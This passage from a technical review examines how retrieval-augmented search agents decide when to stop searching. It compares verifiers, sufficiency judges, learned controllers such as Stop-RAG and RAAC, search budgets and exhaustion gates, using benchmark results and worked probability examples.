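*AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that use many kinds of tools. It uses the term "slots" for the pieces of information a request requires. After each round, a verifier takes the request, the current draft answer and a short summary of the evidence. It outputs whether the answer is complete (a), whether the agent needs another tool call (n), and what is missing. The slots count as closed when a = 1 and n = 0.

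If something is missing, the verifier also gives a reason, and the harness acts on it:

- If the agent has not found the evidence, it makes another tool call.
- If the agent has the evidence but has left it out of the draft, it rewrites the answer without searching.
- If the tool results conflict or keep changing, the harness retries.

Separating the first two cases prevents needless searches, because the agent could otherwise mistake an incomplete draft for a reason to search again. *Harness-Search* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis by having an auditor model check the agent's decision to stop before it takes effect. The auditor tries to write the answer from the evidence, and if it can't, it names the missing fact or connection for the next search to target.

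AgentLoop's verifier reassesses what is missing in each round instead of using a fixed list of slots. An early mistake can therefore be corrected, but the verifier may also miss a requirement that it identified in the previous round. On 96 requests that Zheng and colleagues labelled by hand, with difficult cases over-represented, the verifier had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.91.

When Zheng and colleagues turned off the slot checks, accuracy fell from about 94% to 61% on ToolBench, a set of requests that require calls to several web services. The average number of rounds rose from 3.4 to 7.4. However, they also turned off the step that assembles the final answer, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy came from losing the slot checks.

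### Completion criteria for long reports

A research report has no single answer to check, so the agent needs another way to decide when it is done. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang et al., 2026) describes a system built at Salesforce that prepares sales staff for customer meetings. The system first writes an outline of questions without searching, so that easily found material doesn't determine what the report covers. A planner turns the outline into research steps, and the agent assigned to each step writes the criteria for completing it before starting.

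In one example, the step is to collect projections of Japan's population aged 65 and over. The criteria require the number of people in this group and their share of the total population for 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, along with the growth rate between decades. The figures must come from three named organisations, and the agent must note where they disagree. These criteria are much easier to check than an instruction to "research Japan's ageing population", but they can also be too strict. If one of the organisations had no figure for one of the years, the agent could never meet them, however long it searched.

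Choubey and colleagues tested the system on ten customers and scored its reports from 1 to 5 against 124 questions. Without completion criteria, the average score fell from 4.31 to 4.02. The agents also stopped earlier, with public searches falling from 327 to 224 and internal ones from 90 to 64. The comparison doesn't show how much of the higher score came from the criteria themselves and how much came from roughly 45% more searching. Testing a version told simply to search more would have helped to separate the two effects.

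### When the list of requirements is wrong

HALT writes its claims before the first search, when the intermediate answers are still unknown, and doesn't revise them. The second Lost Gravity claim should ideally name Mack Rides, but the question doesn't mention the company, so the model that writes the claim must either guess the name or leave the claim vague. Roh and Han compared the entities named in generated claims with the annotated pages and found an F1 of 0.70 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.46 on HotpotQA.

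A wrong guess mostly wastes rounds. When none of the generated entities matched an annotated page, HALT never stopped the search. A missing claim is more dangerous, because the search can stop with a gap in the evidence. The question about the two films needs four facts, namely both directors and both dates of death. Yet the model wrote exactly two claims for 986 of the 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, which has many such comparisons. Two claims are enough only if each covers two facts. Roh and Han acknowledge that the claim writer can fail on comparison questions, but they haven't measured how often.

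A vague claim can also match evidence about the wrong thing. *THOR* (2026) describes a question about "the region where Philipsburg is located", meaning the Philipsburg in the Caribbean. A search for its location returned Philipsburg, Pennsylvania. That page would satisfy a claim that specified only the location of Philipsburg, and every later hop would then concern the wrong region. THOR repairs the plan during the search by first looking up what Philipsburg is the capital of. In CoVeR's HotpotQA runs, 68% of the early stops that led to wrong answers had matched a page about the wrong entity, but so had 52% of those that led to right answers, which shows that a false match doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

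Another remedy is to leave blanks in the list of requirements and fill them in during the search, as *REAP* (2025) does with its plans. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) builds a stopping rule on this idea. A requirement might read "When did #1 die?", where #1 stands for the answer to an earlier requirement. The system, CERTIFY, searches for each requirement separately and accepts a passage only if its title names the right subject or a further check by the model confirms it.

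CERTIFY also records how facts combine, using rules of the form "these facts together yield that one". The harness starts with the facts in the accepted passages, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The evidence is sufficient if the answer is among the results. The rules help when there are two routes to an answer, because under a flat list that requires every claim, the evidence would not be sufficient until it covered both. On simple chains of facts, the procedure only checks that every lookup has an accepted passage, and the two methods differed on only 0.5% to 6.5% of all decisions.

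Zhang and Sun tested the system on pairs of questions, one answerable and the other made unanswerable by deleting a needed passage from the collection. On 2WikiMultihopQA, CERTIFY answered 44.3% of the answerable questions and 8.2% of the unanswerable ones. Without its entity check, it answered 20.6% of the unanswerable ones. An adapted version of HALT, which declined to answer unless all its claims matched, answered only 6.6% of the answerable questions. This fits HALT's caution in the Wikipedia pilot.

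In CERTIFY, requirements written from the question alone worked about as well as requirements taken from the annotations. In HALT, by contrast, using generated claims lost more than half of the savings. The blanks in CERTIFY's requirements may explain the difference, since it never has to guess an entity before finding it, but CERTIFY also used a larger model to write its list. It made many more model calls than Search-R1, 17 to 22 per question compared with four.

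An agent that can revise its list could delete a requirement it has failed to meet. In *VeriTrace* (2026), the harness does not let the agent finish while any item on its list lacks a finding, but the agent may remove items that the evidence shows to be irrelevant. The harness checks only that each remaining item has a finding, so the safeguard depends on the agent's judgement of what is relevant.

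## Why an accurate judge can still stop at the wrong moment

HALT's coverage check and TASR's confidence score both produce a verdict in every round. Researchers often report how accurate such verdicts are across many rounds of many runs, but an operator cares more about how often the search stops at the right time. A judge whose verdicts are mostly accurate can still often stop the search at the wrong time.

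### One false stop ends the run

Luo writes the usual rule for stopping on a score as

τ(θ) = min{ t : sₜ ≥ θ },

where sₜ is the judge's score in round t, θ is the threshold and τ is the round in which the search stops. The first score to reach the threshold ends the run, so later scores never count. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the evidence is complete only in round six, and the scores would be 0.2, 0.85, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95. The judge is right about five of the six rounds, but the search ends in round two. The opposite error is usually cheaper. A judge that misses sufficient evidence gets another chance in the next round, at the price of one search.

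Suppose a judge mistakes insufficient evidence for sufficient evidence 5% of the time, and a hard question has six rounds with insufficient evidence. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge is right in all six rounds is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, so the search stops too early 26.5% of the time. The risk is only 5% for a question with one such round, so the same judge is more likely to stop too early on hard questions.

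The errors are probably not independent, because the judge rereads much of the same text each time. A passage that didn't mislead it in round two is unlikely to do so in round three. The errors then cluster in fewer runs, and the overall risk falls towards 5%, the risk if all six verdicts were always the same. Medical statisticians face this problem when they repeatedly test a growing body of patient data. With a 5% false-positive rate per test, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives an overall rate of 14% for five tests and 19% for ten. Independent tests would give 23% and 40%. A judge's error rate may also rise during a search as the evidence nears completion, since a text with three of four needed facts looks more sufficient than a text with none.

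The same problem affects agents that decide for themselves when to answer. *SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about whole novels, includes a formula for their accuracy. If aᵢ is the chance that the agent answers correctly after i searches and eᵢ the chance that it answers wrongly, then

accuracy = Σᵢ aᵢ · Πⱼ₍ⱼ﹤ᵢ₎ (1 − aⱼ − eⱼ).

The product is the chance that the agent is still searching when it reaches that point. If an agent can answer at six points, each with a 20% chance of a right answer and a 5% chance of a wrong one, its accuracy is 66%. Doubling the chance of a wrong answer to 10%, with the chance of a right answer unchanged, lowers accuracy to 59% because the extra wrong answers end runs that could have succeeded later. The formula also assumes that rounds are independent.

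One defence is to require two positive verdicts in a row. In the six-round example, that would cut the risk of a false stop from 26.5% to 1.2% if errors were independent. But if a misleading passage causes one error and stays in the context, the judge will probably make the same error again, so the real benefit is smaller. The rule also delays nearly every correct stop by one search.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used a longer streak of useless results to decide when an agent should give up on a broken search tool. The agents called the tool's irrelevant results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but mostly kept searching. When the harness made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after five useless results in a row, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without this rule, it had answered only one of them by that point. One useless result would have been a poor reason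 to stop, because a reworded query might have worked.

Stopping at the first signal can work if false signals are rare. In *BAGEN* (2026), the harness ended a run as soon as the model predicted that it could not finish the task. The share of runs this ended wrongly ranged from 2.2% with Claude Opus to 6.6% with GPT-5.2. In failed runs, it saved 28% of the tokens with Claude Opus and 64% with GPT-5.2.

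### What another search is worth

A stopping rule should compare the current answer with what the agent could get by continuing. For a single extra search, the value is

V = P(wrong now, right afterwards) − P(right now, wrong afterwards) − c,

where c is the cost of the search, expressed in the same units as accuracy. Suppose the current answer has a 70% chance of being right, and a search would correct a wrong answer 20% of the time and spoil a right one 5% of the time. The expected gain is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and the expected loss is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035, so the search is worth 0.025 before its cost. If the answer has a 90% chance of being right, the same search is worth −0.025 and does harm even if it is free.

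A sufficiency score covers only part of this. It estimates whether the current answer has enough support, but a low score doesn't mean that searching will help. The needed page may not be in the collection at all. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search again or ask a person, and makes the chance of success depend on how many searches have already failed. If q(k) is that chance after k failures, η is the fee for asking and w/a is the expected cost of waiting for a reply, one more search has an expected benefit of

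q(k) · (η + w/a).

The best policy is to stop searching once the number of failures reaches a threshold.

*Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) measured how much each search changed the F1 score by forcing Search-R1 and a similar agent to answer after every round. Most searches left the score unchanged, while a few raised or lowered it a lot. In runs that improved overall, most of the gain came early.

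Tian and colleagues then trained small models to predict these scores during a run. On Search-R1, the best predictions of current answer quality correlated at 0.438 with the true values, compared with 0.321 for predictions of how much the latest search had changed it. The change is harder to predict because it depends on both the old answer and the new one. Even so, a stopping rule that combined the two predictions shortened the average run from 3.21 rounds to 2.86 while keeping 97.6% of the answer quality. The predictors needed no trial answers, which would have taken about as much computation as an ordinary generation step.

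An agent that looks only one search ahead can still stop too early. In the Lost Gravity example, the search that finds Mack Rides may not change the answer about the country, but it is useful because it makes the next search possible.

### Learning the value of continuing

*Stop-RAG* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) trains a controller to look further ahead. The paper treats the search as a finite-horizon Markov decision process, a series of choices with a fixed maximum length, each depending only on the current state. The state is the question and the documents retrieved so far, and the controller can either stop or continue. The only reward is the answer's F1 score, given at the end.

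To create training data, they run the search for all ten rounds on questions with known answers. After each round, the model writes eight answers, and their average F1 becomes the reward rₜ for stopping there. In the simplest version, the training targets are

Q(stop at t) = rₜ

Q(continue at t) = max(rₜ₊₁, …, r_T),

where T is the last round. Suppose the rewards over five rounds are 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. In round two, stopping is worth 0.5 and continuing is worth 0.9, because the controller could still stop in round four. A rule that looked only one round ahead would stop, since the next reward is lower. In round four, continuing is worth only 0.6, so stopping is better.

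That maximum is taken in hindsight, as if the controller would recognise the best later round, so it tends to overstate the value of continuing. The full method, Q(λ), gradually gives more weight to the controller's own estimates of later states. In use, the controller stops when the estimated value of stopping exceeds that of continuing by a margin chosen on separate questions.

Park and colleagues tested the controller on 1,000 questions from each of three test sets. They used their own search pipeline and CoRAG, an existing system with a specially trained answer model. These are the exact-match scores:

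| System and rule | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own pipeline, always ten rounds | 34.5 | 51.0 | 64.9 |
| Own pipeline, prompted model decides | 34.2 | 51.4 | 64.9 |
| Own pipeline, Stop-RAG | 36.8 | 52.4 | 68.2 |
| CoRAG, always ten rounds | 30.9 | 55.0 | 65.3 |
| CoRAG, prompted model decides | 31.1 | 54.9 | 65.4 |
| CoRAG, Stop-RAG | 31.5 | 54.7 | 65.7 |

The 2WikiMultihopQA result with Park and colleagues' own pipeline is the best evidence that timing matters. Stop-RAG and the prompted model used almost the same number of rounds on average (5.1 and 5.0), yet Stop-RAG scored 3.3 points higher. With CoRAG, the scores differ by only a handful of questions, and on HotpotQA Stop-RAG did slightly worse. Park and colleagues suggest that training CoRAG for a fixed number of rounds made it less sensitive to irrelevant passages, which leaves less to gain from stopping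 early.

A version trained on yes/no labels, which recorded only whether stopping was better than continuing, scored 33.3% on MuSiQue. Never stopping early scored 34.5%, and the full method scored 36.8%. The yes/no labels don't distinguish a choice between 0.50 and 0.51 from one between 0.1 and 0.9, although a mistake does far more harm in the second case.

Stop-RAG's reward doesn't penalize searching. The controller learns to stop because extra passages can make answers worse, so it may keep searching for a tiny expected gain. An operator who wants to save money would have to subtract a penalty from the reward for each round.

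### A critic trained on the system's own mistakes

*Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes SIM-RAG, which trains a separate critic to accept or reject answers. In each round, a language model writes an answer and a short rationale. The critic reads both, along with the question and the retrieved text. If the critic rejects the answer, the system searches again.

The training data come from what Yang and colleagues call self-practice. The system is given questions with known answers and attempts an answer in every round. An attempt that matches the known answer becomes an example of "accept", and any other attempt becomes an example of "reject". No person has to label the intermediate steps, and the critic learns from this system's own mistakes.

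With GPT-4 writing the answers and a critic of only 2.85 billion parameters, SIM-RAG scored 39.8% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 35.7% for a single search. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the critic, it did clearly worse on multi-hop questions than a trained critic with 783 million parameters. They suspect GPT-4 is overconfident and accepts too many wrong answers.

To see how much a better critic could add, one experiment replaced the critic with an oracle, a judge that can see the reference answer and accepts only attempts that match it. On 500 HotpotQA questions, the oracle reached 47.2%, while the system with the smaller critic scored about 30%. The oracle's score is an upper limit for that system because no choice among its attempts could do better. This limit is generous because the oracle also accepts lucky guesses that a judge reading only the evidence would have reason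 to reject.

SIM-RAG's labels record whether the current answer is right, while Stop-RAG's record whether further search would lead to a better one. SIM-RAG's critic can therefore reject a wrong answer that more searching would not fix. It may also need retraining when the answer model or the search engine changes. When Luo applied the released critic to Search-R1 on 200 questions, it made eight answers worse and none better. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, says trained stopping decisions generally have this weakness because each is fitted to one model and one collection of text.

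### Asking the judge what is missing

*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and to identify what is missing. The paper gives the example "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" The first search might show that Chris Columbus was the director but not where he was born. The judge would then output "insufficient" and a gap with Chris Columbus as the target and country of birth as the missing attribute. The harness adds the target and attribute to the original question to form the next query.

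GPT-4o-mini labels the training examples, which come from real runs and include their repeated and irrelevant text. On HotpotQA, the resulting 3-billion-parameter judge called the evidence sufficient although a needed page was missing in 6.44% of all cases. In 31.60% of all cases, it called the evidence insufficient although every needed page was there. The second kind of error is safer under a first-crossing rule, but it leads to more searches.

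With the same 8-billion-parameter answer model and keyword search, S2G-RAG scored 43.3% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 32.7% for SIM-RAG. Removing S2G-RAG's judge lowered its score to 27.5%, but this took away both the stopping decision and the targeted queries, so the drop doesn't show how much of the gain came from better stopping. S2G-RAG took 1.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.38 for a single search.

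### A judge added to Search-R1

To isolate the stopping decision, Luo added a judge of this kind to Search-R1 and changed nothing else. The agent could make up to four searches. Before training the judge, Luo checked how much better stopping decisions could help. At each point in 200 HotpotQA runs, Luo used a separate prompt to get an answer from the text retrieved so far, without affecting the run.

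Of the 523 searches, 143 (27.3%) came when this test answer was already right. They were spread over 70 questions. On 60 of these, the agent still ended with the right answer, so the extra searches only cost money. On the other ten, it ended with a wrong answer. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar figure of 27.7% for Search-R1, but that figure counts searches for facts the model could have supplied without searching.

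Luo then calculated what two oracles with access to the answers could achieve:

| Rule | Exact match | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 decides | 46.5% | 523 |
| Oracle that stops at the first right answer | 51.5% | not reported |
| Oracle that only removes unneeded searches | 46.5% | 392 |

Perfect stopping would therefore raise accuracy by five points, or save a quarter of the searches with no loss of accuracy. The remaining 48.5% of questions had no right answer at any point, so they needed better queries, a better collection or a better answer model. Using the same search limit for every question couldn't match either oracle. The test answers were right 43.0% of the time after exactly two searches, 46.0% after three and 47.0% after four.

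### Better ranking, worse answers

In a diagnostic test with a lower baseline, Luo trained a judge on simple labels of "sufficient" or "insufficient". Its average precision rose from 0.732 to 0.828. Average precision measures how well the judge's scores rank good stopping points above bad ones across all states, and a perfect ranking scores 1. But exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5%, and the average number of searches fell from 2.635 to 1.430.

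A judge can rank states well and still stop at the wrong time because average precision ignores the stopping threshold. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes more early rounds over the threshold. The ranking also pools states from all questions, so a judge can rank most of them well and still, in many runs, give one early state a score just high enough to stop the search too soon.

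When Luo also trained the judge to name what was missing, wrong stops fell from 99 to 24 and premature stops from 18 to 4. Exact match recovered to 35.5%, with an average of 2.390 searches. Naming gaps may have improved the judgements, or it may have made the judge more reluctant to stop. Testing the yes/no judge with a higher threshold for stopping would help distinguish these explanations. Exact match was 1.5 points higher than with an untrained judge that used the same structured format, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 4.0.

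For the main test, Luo trained a 2-billion-parameter judge on 3,009 states from 900 other questions. The threshold came from 100 validation questions. It had to give a precision of at least 90%, meaning that at least nine in ten stopping verdicts were right, with at least ten such verdicts. On 800 new questions, the results were:

| Measure | Search-R1 alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 2,081 | 2,004 |
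| Exact match | 44.875% | 44.250% |
| Early stops by the judge | – | 69 |
| Unsafe early stops | – | 27 |

The judge removed 77 searches, or 3.70%, and exact match fell by 0.625 percentage points. The confidence interval for that loss ran from 0 to 1.25 points, within the two-point limit that Luo had set in advance. But 39% of the early stops were unsafe. A stop counted as safe only if the test answer was right and the agent was about to search again. The judge stopped safely on only 42 of the 294 questions where it could have done so.

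The 90% precision target gave little protection because the validation set produced only 11 stopping verdicts, of which 10 were right. A standard 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 11 extends down to 59%. On the new questions, precision was 62%.

### Why the average can hide risky stops

Accuracy held up mainly because the judge stopped the agent early on only 69 of 800 questions. Even if all 27 unsafe stops had replaced a right answer with a wrong one, exact match would have fallen by only 3.4 points. Six questions actually went from right to wrong, and one went from wrong to right. In the other cases, the agent would have been wrong even if it had continued, or the final answer was right despite the unsafe label.

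At least 42 of the 69 early answers (61%) were right, compared with 45% of Search-R1's answers overall, probably because the judge stopped on easier questions. But a user who assumes an early stop means the evidence is complete would be misled much more often than you would expect from the 0.625-point loss. This matters in fact-checking, where someone may act on a single verdict.

The saving also excludes the resources the judge uses. If the judge runs once before every search, it makes about 27 checks for each search it saves. For a net saving, each check would have to use less than one twenty-seventh of the resources of a search round, including the agent's reasoning. Luo didn't measure this. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* points out that when the skipped step is a simple keyword lookup, an extra language model pass uses more resources than the lookup. A judge makes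 more sense where searches are slow or the search provider charges for each one.

### Setting the threshold on whole runs

Because a single false stop can end a run with a wrong answer, an operator should choose the threshold by replaying whole runs. For each candidate threshold, the operator finds where each run would have stopped and counts the wrong early answers. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) describes two statistical methods for choosing the threshold. Learn-then-Test picks one that keeps the error rate below a target with a stated level of confidence. Conformal risk control limits the expected error instead. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses this kind of control to stop a model's reasoning early and lets the user set the tolerated error rate.

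These methods don't require independent rounds. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) gives a guarantee for agents whose actions depend on what they found earlier in the same run. The guarantee requires calibration runs and future runs to be exchangeable, which roughly means that new runs come from the same mix of questions and the same system. A new model or search index could break that assumption.

The operator must also decide which error rate to limit. In Luo's test, unsafe early stops made up 3.4% of all runs but 39% of the runs that the judge stopped. The judge would have met a 5% limit on the first rate but not on the second.

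## Searches that add nothing, and how to detect or train them away

An agent stagnates when it keeps searching but finds nothing new. Stagnation differs from over-search because a stagnating agent may still lack the fact it needs. The agent should stop if it has enough evidence and otherwise try a different kind of query, unless the collection doesn't contain the fact.

FutureSearch's *Deep Research* (2025) gives an early example from its tests of commercial research tools. Asked for the UK's excess deaths per million people by the end of 2023, according to Our World in Data, Perplexity's tool ran variants of the same query six times and kept finding the same four or five sources. It never reached the interactive graph or the dataset that those sources pointed to, both of which contained the number. On another question, OpenAI's tool stopped too early. It had to trace a claim about a shortage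 of cybersecurity workers to its source, but gave up after failing to read an interactive map. Perplexity's tool kept going and found the source.

### When new documents run out

*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg et al., 2026) looked for stagnation in seven agents. Two, ReAct and WebWeaver (which writes an outline as it searches), ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other five ran on models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Each search returned five documents, and a run could last up to 100 rounds.

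To see when an agent could first have answered, the researchers copied its history after each round and, in the copy, told the agent that it had run out of context and had to either answer or reply "no candidate". The original run continued without any trace of this exchange. The researchers could check these answers only on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, which have short reference answers.

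They also measured recall after each round on BrowseComp-Plus and two other sets, NeuCLIR (74 complex topics) and LegalSearch (100 legal questions). Recall rose quickly in the first few rounds and then levelled off for every agent on every set. Over the first 20 rounds, more and more of the results were documents the agent had already seen, and new relevant documents became rare.

Accuracy followed a less uniform pattern. Four agents nearly reached their final accuracy after several rounds but kept searching. AgentCPM-Explore also nearly reached its final accuracy early, but it tended to stop once it had the right answer. GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR improved gradually throughout, so some of their later rounds helped.

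Part of the plateau probably comes from the retriever. All seven agents used the same one on each dataset, and about 20% of the relevant documents in BrowseComp-Plus, 35% in LegalSearch and 40% in NeuCLIR never appeared in any agent's results.

### RAAC's signals and decisions

Soudani and colleagues then built a controller called RAAC (Retrieval-Aware Agent Controller), which can be added to any of these agents. It tracks four signals:

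- Document novelty is the share of the round's documents that the agent has not seen before: Novₜ = |Dₜ \ Eₜ₋₁| / |Dₜ|, where Dₜ is the set of documents from round t and Eₜ₋₁ is everything retrieved before it.
- Criteria coverage is the share of the question's requirements that the evidence addresses: Covₜ = (1/|C|) Σ W(c, t). Here C is the list of criteria, and W is 1 for a criterion that the evidence fully covers, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none.
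- Query diversity is the distance between the latest query and the one before it: Divₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁), where eₜ is the embedding of the query in round t.
- Similarity to the original question is Simₜ = cos(eₜ, e_q), where e_q is the embedding of the user's question.

For example, if two of five documents are new, novelty is 0.4. If the evidence covers two of five criteria fully and one partly, coverage is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.5.

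A prompted model reads the signals, their recent values and its own past decisions, and picks one of three actions:

- It lets the agent continue if novelty is moderate or high, whatever the coverage.
- It intervenes if novelty has fallen over several rounds, especially if the queries are also repetitive. Uncovered criteria are a reason to intervene instead of stopping. A very low similarity to the original question can also trigger an intervention, since the agent may be finding documents that are new but irrelevant.
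- It stops the run if novelty has been near zero for many rounds and several interventions have failed to raise it. Full coverage strengthens the case for stopping.

The prompt contains no numerical thresholds, so the model decides what counts as low. The controller intervenes by calling another prompt, which produces an explanation of why the search is stuck and a very different query. The harness runs the query and adds the explanation, the query and the results to the agent's history.

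In one question, the agent must identify an actress who produced a play in the early 1970s with her second husband, for which both went to prison. Without RAAC, Tongyi-DR spent 89 rounds on generic queries and never answered. With RAAC, the first intervention was based on a guess that the couple lived in Turkey, which did not help. The next was based on a guess that they lived in Greece under the military junta, and its query returned five relevant documents about Tzeni Karezi. The agent answered correctly after 13 rounds.

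Query diversity compares each query only with the previous one, so an agent that alternates between two queries looks diverse. Novelty would still show that the agent is finding nothing new.

### What RAAC changed

These are the results on BrowseComp-Plus, without and with RAAC:

| Agent | Searches | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 14.4 → 18.2 | 11.7 → 12.0 | 18.6 → 30.5 |
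| GPT-oss-20b | 28.3 → 27.0 | 23.0 → 26.4 | 43.0 → 50.7 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 29.6 → 21.7 | 30.5 → 29.7 | 40.1 → 48.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.3 → 36.8 | 32.0 → 34.9 | 55.9 → 59.2 |
| ReAct | 35.3 → 25.4 | 35.7 → 39.1 | 60.9 → 62.6 |
| WebWeaver | 75.0 → 50.7 | 47.8 → 51.3 | 64.9 → 67.2 |
| Tongyi-DR | 77.8 → 33.6 | 37.9 → 47.9 | 48.4 → 59.0 |

On average, the agents made 14 fewer searches and gained about three percentage points in accuracy. Much of this came from Tongyi-DR. Without it, the agents averaged about nine fewer searches and gained about two points.

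AgentCPM-Report had been stopping too early, and RAAC made it search more. Its recall rose by 11.9 points but its accuracy by only 0.3, so it made little use of the extra evidence. AgentCPM-Explore became slightly less accurate with RAAC. On NeuCLIR, it ran half as many searches and its recall fell from 52.1% to 42.5%, a statistically significant loss. It already tended to stop at the right time, which may be why it had little to gain.

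RAAC stopped 61.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus runs. Of these runs, 35% found more relevant documents than the same agents did when running alone, and 18% found fewer.

Low novelty is an ambiguous signal, because it can mean either that an agent is stuck or that it is checking its answer. In one of the harmful stops, Tongyi-DR had found *Lipstick*, the short film that the question asked for, and ran one more query to check that its director had made no other short film about bullying. The query returned nothing new, so RAAC stopped the run, and the final answer never named the film. In another run, RAAC lengthened the search from 32 rounds to 63 because it kept suggesting new ways to find out which university a film director had attended, a fact that the collection didn't contain.

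### Where the gains came from

Soudani and colleagues also ran RAAC with some of the signals removed. The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, with the number of searches in parentheses. Every version kept the similarity to the original question.

| Signals | GPT-oss-20b | GLM-4.7 | WebWeaver | Tongyi-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 23.0% (28.3) | 32.0% (50.3) | 47.8% (75.0) | 37.9% (77.8) |
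| Novelty, coverage, diversity | 26.4% (27.0) | 34.9% (36.8) | 51.3% (50.7) | 47.9% (33.6) |
| Novelty, diversity | 24.5% (25.5) | 33.9% (35.3) | 51.8% (42.1) | 49.1% (31.3) |
| Coverage, diversity | 17.2% (12.3) | 26.9% (14.7) | 43.2% (25.6) | 45.6% (18.1) |
| Diversity | 25.2% (31.3) | 36.5% (51.8) | 51.2% (74.0) | 46.3% (57.2) |

Soudani and colleagues conclude that novelty is the most useful signal. Removing it made the controller stop much too early, and accuracy fell for all four agents. But diversity alone gave about the same accuracy as the full set of signals while saving few searches, except with Tongyi-DR. This suggests that the accuracy gains came mostly from the interventions and novelty mainly helped the controller decide when it was safe to stop.

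RAAC's gains on BrowseComp-Plus don't depend much on coverage, since all four agents in the table also improved without it. Another agent, AgentCPM-Explore, did worse, with RAAC lowering its accuracy from 30.5% to 26.3% when coverage was left out. This matters because BrowseComp-Plus questions spell out their criteria, which makes coverage unusually easy to track. On the other two sets, a model had to infer the criteria, and using coverage usually made recall worse. With Tongyi-DR on NeuCLIR, for example, recall was 47.9% with coverage and 55.6% without it.

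A more serious confound is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the controller and wrote the new queries, so five of the agents were getting hints from a stronger model. In the Karezi run, for instance, Claude suggested looking in Greece. The best evidence that RAAC can work without this advantage comes from ReAct and WebWeaver, which also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gained 3.4 and 3.5 points while making about 10 and 24 fewer searches, although only WebWeaver's accuracy gain was statistically significant. Tongyi-DR's ten-point gain may depend much more on Claude's knowledge. Running the controller on each agent's own model would show how much.

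RAAC added only about 10% to the time the agents spent on reasoning and retrieval. It could increase the cost by a larger proportion, because an operator of a 4-billion-parameter agent would also pay for repeated calls to a much larger model.

### Search budgets

A hard limit on the number of searches guarantees that a run ends, even if the agent doesn't notice it is stuck. An operator can also tell the agent about the limit, hoping it will plan its searches better. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their experiment with a broken search tool, which returned paragraphs belonging to other questions.

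Zhang and colleagues gave models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a stated budget of eight actions, and the models mostly answered on the eighth. When they doubled the budget, the models moved their answers to the sixteenth action, made about twice as many calls to a broken tool, and got no more answers right. So the stated budget affected when the models answered but didn't make them respond to the evidence.

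A written rule to answer after five useless results didn't solve the problem either, because the models followed it only partly or not at all. When shown a running count of useless results, they still didn't use it to decide when to stop. When the harness enforced the rule, the stopping point was the same under both budgets.

The enforced rule didn't always give better answers than a stated budget. Across a mix of working, broken and recovering tools, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 47.4% of questions with the rule and 46.4% with the budget, while Qwen2.5-7B did better with the budget. The rule's main advantage was that it kept the agent from using up every permitted search on a failed tool. Zhang and colleagues also found that the rule and the budget work well together.

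The limit of five suits tools that recover after at most three failures, as they did in this experiment. If a tool takes longer to recover, the harness may end the search just before the tool starts working again.

### Testing whether a search is exhausted

A harness can also detect stagnation without asking a model. Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, describe search as a series of decisions by an agent that sees only fragments of a large collection. The agent should maximise

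E[success − λ · Σₜ cost(aₜ)],

where E denotes an average over tasks, success is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, aₜ is the action in round t, and λ sets how much cost matters. Kausik and colleagues don't solve this problem exactly. They propose a simple test, called an exhaustion gate, to catch searches that are no longer worth their cost:

stagnatedₜ = 1 if Jₜ ≥ τ_J and Uₜ ≤ τ_U, and 0 otherwise.

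Jₜ is the word overlap between the current query and recent ones, or the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across them. Uₜ is the share of retrieved passages that are new, the same idea as RAAC's novelty. If the test is positive for a set number of rounds in a row, the harness makes the agent answer.

Suppose an agent searches for "UK excess deaths per million 2023" and then for "total UK excess deaths per million 2023". The queries share six of seven distinct words, so J is 0.86. If the second query returns only pages the agent has already retrieved, U is 0 and the round counts as stagnated. If it returns several new pages, the agent can continue even though the queries are nearly the same.

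Requiring both conditions prevents some premature stops but also misses some stagnation. An agent that words every query differently can keep retrieving the same pages without triggering the gate. The gate would probably also miss the broken tool in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, because the irrelevant paragraphs it returned could be new each time. A relevance check would be more useful there, and it can be simple. Zhang and colleagues found that counting the words a result shares with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgement.

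Kausik and colleagues compared their gate with a model's judgement of whether the search had stalled. The agent was IRCoT, answering questions about code repositories:

| Who decides | Change in accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion gate | +16.2 points | −39.0% |
| Model with a neutral prompt | −5.0 points | −56.4% |
| Model told to be conservative | −3.3 points | +159.0% |

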